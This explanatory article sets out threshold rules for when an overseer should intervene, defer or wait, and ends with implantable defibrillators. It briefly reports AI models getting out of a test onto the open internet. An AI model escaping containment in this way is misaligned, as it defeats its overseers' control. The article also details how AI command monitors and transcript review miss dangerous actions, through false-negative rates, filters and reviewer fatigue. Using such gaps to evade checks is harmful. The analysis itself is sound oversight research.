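# When an overseer should intervene and when it should hold back under uncertainty

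## What an overseer decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

An overseer is a person or mechanism that watches another agent and can interrupt, correct, redirect or stop it. Examples include a consultant supervising a junior doctor, a social media moderator, and a program that checks each command before an AI system runs it. An intervention is any act that changes what the agent does, from a warning to a shutdown. Overseers have to decide from incomplete signs of trouble, so they sometimes interrupt work that was going well and sometimes let an error through.

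Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight of AI as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, and then act or do nothing. They include the harm of a mistaken intervention as a factor in whether to act. However, the overseer of an AI system is often not human.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run in a mode where a second model checks the agent's riskier commands before they execute and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to clean up old branches in a code repository, and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent keeps running, receives the reason for the refusal, and looks for a safer route.

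The same product halts the agent after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, and hands the matter to the user. If the agent is running without a user, the software ends the process.

In steering, engineers shift the numbers a language model computes while producing its next word, in a direction they have found to be associated with some behaviour, such as refusing a request. Steering is also an intervention because it changes what the model writes, even though it blocks nothing.

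Flagged cases wait in a review queue for a person to decide them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them.

### Acting or not, against harmful or harmless

If left alone, each case an overseer watches will either go well or end in harm or failure. The overseer either intervenes or does not, so there are four possible outcomes, and two of them are mistakes.

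| | The case is harmful or failing | The case would have gone well |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer intervenes** | Harm prevented | False intervention |
| **The overseer does not act** | Missed error | Work continues undisturbed |

Statisticians call a false intervention a false positive and a missed error a false negative. Missed errors are discovered more often because they tend to break something or hurt someone. Whether an intervention was false depends on what would have happened without it, and once the overseer has blocked a command, nobody finds out whether the command was safe.

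Sorting actions into the table's columns also assumes that harmfulness is a fact on which informed people agree. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same 125 actions of a coding agent as each. The cautious reviewer marked 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Simulated reviewers are a weak stand-in for people, and Turan deliberately chose actions that were hard to judge. Still, whether a borderline action counts as harmful depends partly on who reviews it.

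An overseer that does not intervene either abstains, letting the watched agent continue, or defers, passing the decision to someone else, usually a human reviewer. Claude Code defers when it halts after three blocks and waits for the user, and the agent can do no damage in the meantime. In a queue of old transcripts, the agent finished its work before anyone looked, so deferring had the same effect on that work as abstaining. With 50 human readings for 100,000 flags, or one in 2,000, the review depends almost entirely on the automated filters that choose the 50. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person.

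### The threshold

Suppose the overseer must either intervene or abstain, and cannot defer. Let *p* be the probability that the case is harmful, given everything the overseer has seen. Let *C* be the loss from a false intervention and *L* the loss from a missed error. Assume intervening in a harmful case prevents all the harm and causes no other loss.

Intervening then costs *C* if the case is harmless and nothing if it is harmful, which averages out at (1 − *p*)*C*. Abstaining costs *L* if the case is harmful and nothing otherwise, an average of *pL*. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

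*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

***p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)**

The right-hand side is the threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the overseer intervenes. The intervention value, *pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*, is the expected outcome if the overseer acts minus the expected outcome if it does not, and it is zero at the threshold.

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed error is relative to a false intervention. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed error is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, at 19 times it is 5%, and at 99 times it is 1%. An overseer guarding against something very bad should therefore expect to be wrong most of the times it acts. At a threshold of 1%, it can be right to interrupt nearly 99 harmless cases to stop one harmful one, so a long record of false interventions does not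 by itself prove that the threshold is badly set.

The rule is best known from medicine. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975 for doctors deciding on treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits their article with introducing the threshold to clinical decision making. Pauker and Kassirer wrote *B* for the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* for the net harm of treating one who does not. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the resulting threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C*, then multiplying top and bottom by *C*, gives the formula above.

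The medical notation has the advantage that *B* is explicitly a difference, the outcome for a sick patient with treatment minus the outcome without it, so it already accounts for any side effects that the sick patient suffers. *L* should be read the same way whenever intervening on a harmful case has downsides of its own. Pauker and Kassirer's later article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing before deciding, which replaces the single threshold with two.

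### A monitor that is usually right, and a flag that usually is not

Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all watched cases that are harmful or failing, is 0.1%. A monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions (its sensitivity) and 2% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

The monitor raises 95 true flags and 1,998 false ones (2% of the 99,900 harmless actions). Of the 2,093 flagged actions, 95 are harmful, so a flagged action has about a 4.5% chance of being harmful.

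Now suppose a false intervention carries a loss of 1 and a missed error a loss of 19. The threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and the probability that a flagged action is harmful falls below it, so a flag alone does not justify intervening. The total losses also favor holding back. An overseer that intervenes on every flag incurs a loss of 2,093, with 1,998 from false interventions and 95 from the five harmful actions that the monitor missed, while an overseer that ignores the monitor incurs 1,900.

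The result is a close one, and modest changes reverse it.

| | Harmful actions | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged action is harmful | Threshold | Cost of acting on every flag | Cost of acting on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 5% | 2,093 | 1,900 |
| Base rate doubles | 200 | 190 | 1,996 | 8.7% | 5% | 2,186 | 3,800 |
| *L* doubles to 38 | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 2.6% | 2,188 | 3,800 |

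Doubling the base rate nearly doubles the chance that a flag is right, while doubling *L* roughly halves the threshold without changing that chance. Either way, the overseer should now act on every flag. This sensitivity is a problem in practice because the base rate of rare misconduct is often the number an overseer knows least well, and an estimate of it could easily be off by a factor of two.

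Improving the monitor's sensitivity would not have been enough in the starting case. Even if it caught all 100 harmful actions, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1.8% would raise that share above 5%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, concluding that false alarms are the limiting factor when intrusions are rare.

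The same arithmetic applies to searches of AI transcripts, on a far larger scale. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had got out of a test and onto the open internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review and found four such models. Even if a thousand of the flagged transcripts had been real cases, only about one flag in 9,200 would have been correct.

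### Moving the cutoff

Most monitors produce a score, and someone chooses the score at which the monitor raises a flag. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) showed that for diagnostic tests with a continuous scale, changing the cutoff changes both the sensitivity and the specificity, the share of healthy people the test correctly clears. Suppose a stricter cutoff gives the example monitor 80% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. It now misses 20 harmful actions instead of five, but it raises only about 500 false flags, and 14% of its flags are correct. Acting on every flag costs about 880, less than half of what either policy cost before.

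Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering concerned with picking signals out of noise, has a formula for the best cutoff. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, it depends on the base rate, the ratio of the costs and how well the detector separates targets from noise. In terms of odds, with *b* for the base rate, the overseer should act when the evidence is more than

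((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*C*/*L*)

times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one. For the starting case this is 999/19, about 53. A flag is 95%/2%, or 47.5, times as likely to come from a harmful action, so it falls a little short. (The theory has its own "detection sensitivity", written *d′*, which measures how far apart harmful and harmless cases lie on the detector's scale. It stays put when the cutoff moves. Sensitivity in the medical sense does not.)

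Anthropic's command monitor handles this trade-off in two stages. A quick filter, set to err toward blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower model then rechecks the commands the filter blocked. With both stages, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4%, but missed dangerous commands rose to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 real incidents.

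If one command in a thousand were dangerous (an assumed figure), the second stage would be worthwhile unless a missed error were more than about 780 times as harmful as a wrongful block. A wrongful block usually means one retry for the agent. Many programming slips do less damage than 780 retries, but losing a company's production database does much more. Anthropic similarly advises against using the system in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

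### Where the probability and the costs come from

The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases to which a monitor assigns 80%, about 80% should turn out harmful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration for agents' confidence in their own success, and distinguishes it from discrimination, the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. A monitor can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, if it reports 8% when the true probability is 4%, an overseer with a 5% threshold will intervene in cases that it should leave alone.

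How bad each error would be is harder to check than a probability, because no later event reveals it. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked groups of postgraduate students with healthcare experience to list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, then divide 100 points among them. The share given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold, for the same reason that the threshold above is *C* / (*C* + *L*). For starting treatment against drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups settled on just over 50%. For moving HIV patients to second-line drugs in a poor country, one group arrived at 24% and another at 46%, or 42% when it repeated the weighing. The first group thought a missed switch was about three times as bad as a needless one, while the second thought the two were roughly equally bad.

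When some of the same students judged descriptions of individual tuberculosis patients, they were ready to treat at 36%. These were classroom exercises with 95 participants in all, and clinicians responsible for real patients might agree more closely. Still, a spread from 24% to 46% on one question is wide enough to reverse many decisions, and the formula cannot show which group was right.

Designers of AI monitors face the same problem but usually discuss it less. Turan treated letting a catastrophic command through as 50 times worse than asking the user a needless question, and found that the best policy under that weighting was to ask about almost everything. Turan acknowledges that the figure of 50 was a choice and that a lower ratio would have changed the result.

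*C* also depends on what the overseer does. A blocked command has to be retried. A broader stop delays harmless work along with harmful work, as when Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor for them, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A single monitor may reasonably have a low threshold for blocking a command and a high one for pausing whole environments.

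A subtler mistake is to count the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how this happens with blood clots. Treatment is meant to prevent recurrence, but recurrence also defines the disease, so it enters both the probability and the value of the outcome. An overseer can make the same mistake with a kind of command that does damage one time in ten, with a loss of 190 when it does. The overseer can correctly let *p* be the chance that a command is of this kind and set *L* to the average loss, 19, or let *p* be the chance of actual damage and set *L* to 190. If it combines the chance of damage with a loss of 19, it applies the one-in-ten chance twice and will be far too slow to act.

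Finally, the formula treats each case as independent, but a human overseer's earlier cases can affect how they handle later ones. People who receive many needless warnings tend to ignore later ones, which is called alert fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, and the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. The low starting rate may not be a good guide to how a careful engineer would perform, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. These limitations less easily explain why refusals declined within sessions.

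Besides causing an interruption, a false flag makes the reviewer a little worse at the next case. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request, down to a floor of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. The fatigue curve is an assumption, so the exact percentages mean little, but any reviewer who tires fast enough will produce the same pattern.

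### What the basic rule leaves out

The derivation assumed that intervening on a harmful case always prevents the harm, but treatments can fail and agents can get around blocks. *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to treatments that sometimes do not work. If an intervention prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the benefit of acting falls from *L* to *eL* and the threshold rises to *C*/(*C* + *eL*). However bad the harm, an overseer with a less effective intervention should therefore require a higher probability of harm before using it. With *C* = 1, *L* = 19 and an intervention that works half the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%.

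Interventions can also do damage, so an overseer needs to know two more rates. The recovery rate is the share of cases headed for failure that an intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate is the share of cases headed for success that an intervention turns into failures. Both are properties of the intervention and cannot be learned by making the monitor more accurate.

The formula also leaves out time. Some overseers can delay a case while they gather evidence or ask a reviewer. Others watch a process in which the harm grows the longer they wait, or a command that takes effect as soon as it runs.

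## Rules for asking a reviewer or waiting for more evidence

The threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*) applies when the overseer decides alone and at once. Many overseers can instead ask a person to review the case or wait for more evidence. Both options have drawbacks, and they are worthwhile only if what the overseer learns could change its decision.

### The reject option

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an input, a choice statisticians call the reject option. In the simplest version, either kind of mistake carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, which is to reject whenever the probability of the first class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the machine classifies the input on its own only when that probability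 is below 20% or above 80%.

An overseer's two mistakes rarely cost the same. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives a version for unequal costs, which is easy to derive here. Suppose a reviewer is always right and costs *k* per case. Leaving the case alone costs *pL* on average, so review is cheaper when *p* is above *k*/*L*. Intervening costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so review is cheaper when *p* is below 1 − *k*/*C*. Review is therefore the best choice when

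***k*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*C***

A value of *p* can satisfy this only if *k* is less than *CL*/(*C* + *L*), which is 0.95 in the earlier example, where *C* = 1 and *L* = 19.

In that example, a flagged action had a 4.5% chance of being harmful. The expected loss is 0.86 for leaving it alone and 0.95 for intervening, so asking a reviewer, at 0.5, gives the lowest loss. Reviewing all 2,093 flags would give a loss of about 1,047. The five harmful actions the monitor never flagged add 95, for a total of about 1,140, compared with 1,900 for ignoring the monitor and 2,093 for intervening on every flag.

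Two thresholds, 2.6% and 50%, now replace the single threshold of 5%. The monitor's probabilities need to be accurate near those two values, but not between them, since the overseer sends an action to review whether its chance of being harmful is 10% or 30%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each class of data instead.

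A probability can also be wrong because the case is unlike the monitor's training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes rejecting an ambiguous case, where the evidence supports both answers, from rejecting a novel one, where there was little or no training data. A monitor might give a command from an unfamiliar tool a 0.1% chance of being harmful with no basis for the number. That command would fall outside the review band and go through without review, so an overseer needs a separate test for unfamiliar cases.

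### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of harmful cases and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones. Review then costs the reviewer's time plus the expected cost of those errors:

*k* + 0.2*pL* + 0.1(1 − *p*)*C*

For the flagged action, missed harm adds 0.17 to the total for review, and needless stops add 0.10. At *k* = 0.5 the total is 0.77, and review is still the best option. At *k* = 0.6 it is 0.87, and leaving the action alone is slightly better.

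| Reviewer | Cost of reviewing the flagged action | Review is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, *k* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.6% and 50% |
| Fallible, *k* = 0.5 | 0.77 | 3.9% and 8.5% |
| Fallible, *k* = 0.6 | 0.87 | 4.6% and 6.4% |

The reviewer's errors matter most for the cases that look most dangerous. A perfect reviewer is worth consulting up to a 50% chance of harm, but with this reviewer, the overseer should intervene without asking when the chance is above 8.5%. Even if the reviewer's time were free, the limit would be about 19%, because above that the reviewer's approval can't bring the chance of harm below the 5% threshold for intervening. For example, a case with a 20% chance of harm still has a 5.3% chance after this reviewer has cleared it, so the overseer would have to intervene whatever the reviewer said.

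The calculation treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, although alert fatigue can raise them as the overseer sends more cases for review.

### Learning to defer

An average error rate also hides large differences between kinds of case. The reviewer who misses 20% of harmful actions overall might miss only 5% of crude deletions but half of the harmful changes to access settings. If the monitor gives both kinds the same 4.5% chance of harm, and *k* is 0.5, the expected loss from review is 0.64 for a deletion and 1.03 for an access change. The overseer should ask about the deletion but allow the access change without review.

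Learning to defer is a family of methods for learning from data which cases a machine should hand to a person. In Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's 2020 version, the system compares the machine's and the person's expected error on each case and hands over the decision if the person's is lower. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time on some kind of case, it should keep those cases when the person is wrong 15% of the time on them and hand them over when the person is wrong 2% of the time. Chow's rule would treat both situations alike because it considers only the machine's uncertainty.

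To estimate the human reviewer's error, the system needs past cases with known right answers that both a reviewer and the machine judged. Such cases are hard to find for rare misconduct by AI agents, because few harmful cases exist and human reviewers have judged even fewer.

### Choosing what to ask the reviewer

Deferring in this way hands over the whole decision. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) instead split a decision into parts and ask a person about only some of them. They test this on peer review, dividing the assessment of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigor of the evidence.

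A language model first rates every aspect of a paper. A selection rule picks a few aspects for a person to rate, up to a fixed budget. A statistical model then fills in estimates of the missing human ratings and predicts the paper's average reviewer score. The best selection is the one that most reduces the expected squared error of that prediction. This assumes that the human ratings are the truth. If the score also depends linearly on the ratings, the value of asking about a single aspect is

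(weight of the aspect)² × (variance in the human rating that the AI's ratings do not explain)

Here "weight" means how much the predicted score changes with the unexplained part of the human rating. The value of having a person rate an aspect is its squared weight times its unexplained variance. This is 0.04 for an aspect with a weight of 2 and an unexplained variance of 0.01, and 0.025 for one with a weight of 0.5 and an unexplained variance of 0.1. The person should rate the first aspect, even though the AI predicts the human rating of the second less accurately.

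Tan and colleagues tested the method on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. When asked for an overall score, the model GPT-5-mini was off by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model fitted to its ratings of the ten aspects was off by about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human rating reduced the error to below 0.55. With two or three human ratings, most selection rules did as well as a model given all the human ratings. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings were less accurate, this took four or five.

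Asking people about the aspects where they were likely to disagree most with the AI did worse than the rules that minimized expected error. Choosing different aspects for each paper also did worse than using the same few for every paper, apparently because 3,400 papers were too few to learn the more complicated rule.

These results probably overstate the savings. A language model extracted the "human" ratings from finished reviews, so no reviewer answered a selected question. The reviewers had read the whole paper and had also given the scores that the method was trying to predict. Someone asked only about a paper's originality would still have to read much of it, so a fifth of the ratings could take far more than a fifth of the work.

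### Limiting missed support

All of these calculations need either a value for the reviewer's time or a fixed budget. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) instead start with a limit on one kind of mistake. Their agent can answer alone or seek support, such as from a person, a tool or extra information. In three of their four tasks, support counts as beneficial if the agent would be wrong alone and right with support. The missed-support error is the share of cases where support would have been beneficial but the agent acted alone, out of all cases where support would have been beneficial. The goal is to seek support as rarely as possible while keeping that share below a chosen limit.

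Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to seek support whenever the probability that it would help exceeds a threshold. An agent should therefore not ask when no available support would improve its answer, even if it is very unsure of that answer.

The difficulty is that nobody finds out whether support would have helped unless the agent gets it. Their algorithm deals with this by sometimes asking at random:

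1. The algorithm gives each case a score between 0 and 1 for how likely support is to help.
2. If the score reaches the current threshold, the agent seeks support. If not, the agent still seeks it with a small fixed probability, such as 10%.
3. When support helps in a case below the threshold, the algorithm lowers the threshold sharply, because each such discovery stands for many missed ones. When support helps in a case above the threshold, the algorithm raises it slightly.
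4. The algorithm can also use the results to improve the score.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about how cases arise or how good the score is, but it becomes useful only after many cases. With 10% random checks, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula allows the error to exceed its limit by up to 69 percentage points after 1,000 beneficial cases, and by up to 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the error still settled near the limit.

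Those experiments covered three language models on four tasks: medical diagnosis, questions about database tables, planning for a household robot, and mathematics. The models were poor judges of when they needed help. On the mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for support 65% of the time, though support would have helped in only 4% of cases. On diagnosis, the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B asked 23% of the time but missed 71% of the cases where support would have helped. For each model and task, Kiyani and colleagues set the limit on missed support to the error rate the model had when deciding for itself. Using a score learned from the prompt text, the algorithm then sought support less often than the model had in all 12 combinations of model and task. Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence gave erratic results, sometimes worse than letting the model decide.

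The support in these tests was a tool, extra information or a stronger model, so the results provide little evidence about tired or mistaken human reviewers. The missed-support error also doesn't count the cases that support makes worse. Qwen's diagnoses were right 37.4% of the time without support and 36.9% with it. Support corrected a wrong answer in 10.6% of cases, so it must have turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 11%. The best policy for Qwen may have been to ask for support very rarely, but a strict limit on missed support would have pushed it to ask more often.

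### Waiting as a decision

An overseer watching a process can also get more information by letting it run. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for deciding, after each observation, whether to stop or keep observing. The overseer divides the probability of the observations so far in a failing run by their probability in a healthy one. It intervenes if this ratio rises to an upper boundary, clears the run if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise keeps watching.

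The boundaries depend on the error rates the overseer will accept. If α is the acceptable chance of stopping a healthy run and β the acceptable chance of clearing a failing one, they are approximately

upper: (1 − β)/α  lower: β/(1 − α)

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the overseer intervenes when the ratio reaches 90 and clears the run when it falls to about 0.1. Suppose 40% of steps go wrong in a failing run and 20% in a healthy one. Each bad step doubles the ratio and each good step multiplies it by 0.75. The overseer would intervene after seven bad steps in a row or clear the run after eight good ones, while a mixed record would take longer.

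The sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, if the steps are independent and the overseer knows both failure rates. But its boundaries don't depend on the base rate of failing runs. If one run in a thousand is failing, a likelihood ratio of 90 in favor of failure means only an 8% chance that this run is failing.

### Learn then Bet

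An AI agent's steps are not independent, since one failed edit often leads to another, and nobody knows the two failure rates in advance. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that learns from past runs and bounds the rate of false interventions during a new run.

The method starts with complete runs, each labeled as a success or a failure. A search program combines simple conditions, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps", into a monitor that either fires or doesn't at each step. The program looks for a monitor that fires on a much larger share of steps in failing runs than in successful ones, and sets a reference rate (78% in the experiment) between those two shares.

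During a new run, the overseer keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each step on which the monitor fires raises the score by about 6.6%, and every other step lowers it by about 23%. The overseer intervenes if the score reaches 100. No score is low enough to clear a run, so otherwise the overseer keeps watching.

The bound comes from an argument about gambling. If the monitor fires on no more than 78% of steps in a successful run, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and has no edge. That gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts, so the overseer can check the score at every step without accumulating false alarms.

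The actual guarantee is weaker than 1%. The experiment's settings allowed 10% of successful runs to exceed the reference rate, which brings the bound to 11% even if that rate is exactly right. A further allowance covers errors in learning the monitor, and the experiment had only 34 successful runs to learn from. The method also assumes that future runs resemble past ones of the same kind, which may not hold for a new model or a new type of task.

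Chen and colleagues tested the method on a small coding agent, using 180 software tasks for learning and 120 for evaluation. The method stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-intervention rate of 13.6%. With so few successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 35%. The monitor fired on all 73 steps of one successful run and one failing run, so the two had the same evidence score throughout, and the method stopped both.

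About 91% of the monitor's stops were correct, mostly because the agent failed in 82% of runs. The monitor was only 2.2 times as likely to stop a failing run as a successful one. If the agent had failed in 10% of runs, the same monitor would have been right in only about 19% of its stops.

Stopping early saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that language models process and companies charge for), but it cut the number of solved tasks from 22 to 19 out of 120. The agent solved about a third more tasks per token, so an operator with a large supply of similar tasks could solve more of them with the same number of tokens. An operator who needed these specific 120 tasks done would have three fewer solved.

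The guarantee covers only the decision to intervene, not whether the intervention helps. Chen and colleagues state that the effect of the action depends on the application. They suggest handing the work to a stronger model or making the agent try something different, but their experiment only stopped runs. Stopping a run cannot turn a failure into a success, so its recovery rate is zero. A different response to the same signal could have a much higher recovery rate, but it would need its own test.

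### Harm and interventions that cannot be undone

How long to wait depends on what can still be put right afterward. Suppose a short wait will show for certain whether a case is harmful. Let *d* be the share of the harm that happens during the wait and cannot be undone. Let *r* be the share of the cost of a false intervention that remains if the overseer reverses it once the evidence arrives. Waiting costs *pdL* on average and acting now costs (1 − *p*)*rC*, so the overseer should act now when

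*p* > *rC*/(*rC* + *dL*)

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 19, the thresholds for acting before the evidence arrives are as follows.

| | All of the harm happens at once (*d* = 1) | A tenth of the harm happens during the wait (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversing the intervention recovers nine-tenths of its cost (*r* = 0.1)** | 0.5% | 5% |
| **The intervention cannot be reversed (*r* = 1)** | 5% | 34% |

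Immediate, irreversible harm favors acting early. If a command would delete a database that has no backup, waiting for proof means letting it run. If the overseer can also easily reverse its intervention, it should act even when the probability of harm is as low as 0.5%. Slow harm and an irreversible intervention favor waiting, because the overseer can still intervene later but cannot undo an intervention. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value.

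Waiting is worth less if the evidence it brings is inconclusive. Temporarily pausing the agent also limits the evidence, because the overseer can't watch it take further steps, so someone has to investigate what it has already done. When deciding whether to ask for a review, the overseer should weigh the time and effort it takes and, if the agent keeps working during the review, the harm it may do in the meantime.

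An implanted heart defibrillator belongs in the bottom right of the table when a fast rhythm leaves time to observe a few more beats, because a shock can't be undone.

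## Heart defibrillators that wait longer before giving a shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire running into the heart, and treats dangerous rhythms automatically. The worst of these is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump no blood. Ventricular tachycardia, in which the lower chambers beat too fast, can kill, turn into fibrillation, or stop by itself after a few seconds. Exercise and disorders of the upper chambers, such as atrial fibrillation, also make the heart race, but the resulting fast heartbeat rarely requires a shock.

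### How the device decides

The device first checks whether the heart rate has stayed above a programmed limit for a programmed time. It can then run further checks, which Fleeman and Aleong (2019) describe in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, while exercise raises the heart rate gradually. The tachycardia is also usually regular, unlike atrial fibrillation. Its electrical signal tends to differ in shape from that of a normal beat, so one manufacturer's devices withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match a stored normal one. Devices often skip these further checks at the fastest rates.

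Treatment is either a shock or antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, painless pulses that can interrupt the rhythm. Cardiologists call a treatment "appropriate" if the rhythm was ventricular and "inappropriate" if it was not. An appropriate treatment can still be a false intervention, because the rhythm might have stopped on its own.

Doctors used to program implantable defibrillators (ICDs) to act within seconds and at fairly low heart rates. They believed that any delay could let the patient deteriorate and die, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022). A very low threshold makes sense if missing a dangerous rhythm means death and a needless shock causes only a fright.

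However, a needless shock can do more than frighten a patient. Fleeman and Aleong describe shocks as extremely uncomfortable and sometimes traumatic, and cite a study in which 51% of patients had coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, after an inappropriate shock. Needless shocks were also common in the large early trials, with rates as high as 13% to 17%.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

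In 2012 Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, which tested whether ICDs could safely treat fewer rhythms. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients had weakened hearts but no history of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, so they were getting the device as a precaution, known as primary prevention. The settings and results below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*. The hazard ratios compare the rate of events under each new setting with the rate under the conventional one, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

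| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **170–199 beats a minute** | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| **200–249 beats a minute** | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| **250 or more** | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| **Had inappropriate therapy** | 20% | 4% | 5% |
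| **Hazard ratio** | | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| **Had appropriate therapy** | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| **Fainted** | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| **Died** | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| **Hazard ratio for death** | | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) |

Both new settings cut inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters. Most of the drop was in inappropriate pacing, which fell from 17% of patients to 2% with high-rate programming and 3% with delayed programming. Inappropriate shocks fell from 4% to 2% and 3%, respectively, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

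About 34 patients died with conventional programming, 16 with high-rate programming and 21 with delayed programming. The reduction with delayed programming was not statistically significant, since its confidence interval extends just past 1. But the interval makes a substantial increase in deaths unlikely, which matters more to a doctor worried about the danger of waiting.

The trial also tracked fainting, because if a device waits too long to treat a dangerous rhythm, blood pressure falls and the patient may pass out. Only 22 or 23 patients fainted in each arm, so the trial could have missed a moderate increase.

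### PREPARE and ADVANCE III

An earlier study, PREPARE, had similar results. Its researchers programmed the defibrillators of 700 primary-prevention patients with longer detection times and more use of pacing before shocks. In the first year, 9% of these patients received a shock, compared with 17% of earlier patients whose doctors had chosen the settings, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of wearable defibrillators by De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026). Fainting caused by arrhythmia did not increase. However, the 691 comparison patients came from two previous trials, according to MDedge's *ICD programming safely slashes needless shocks*, so differences between the groups could account for some of the gap.

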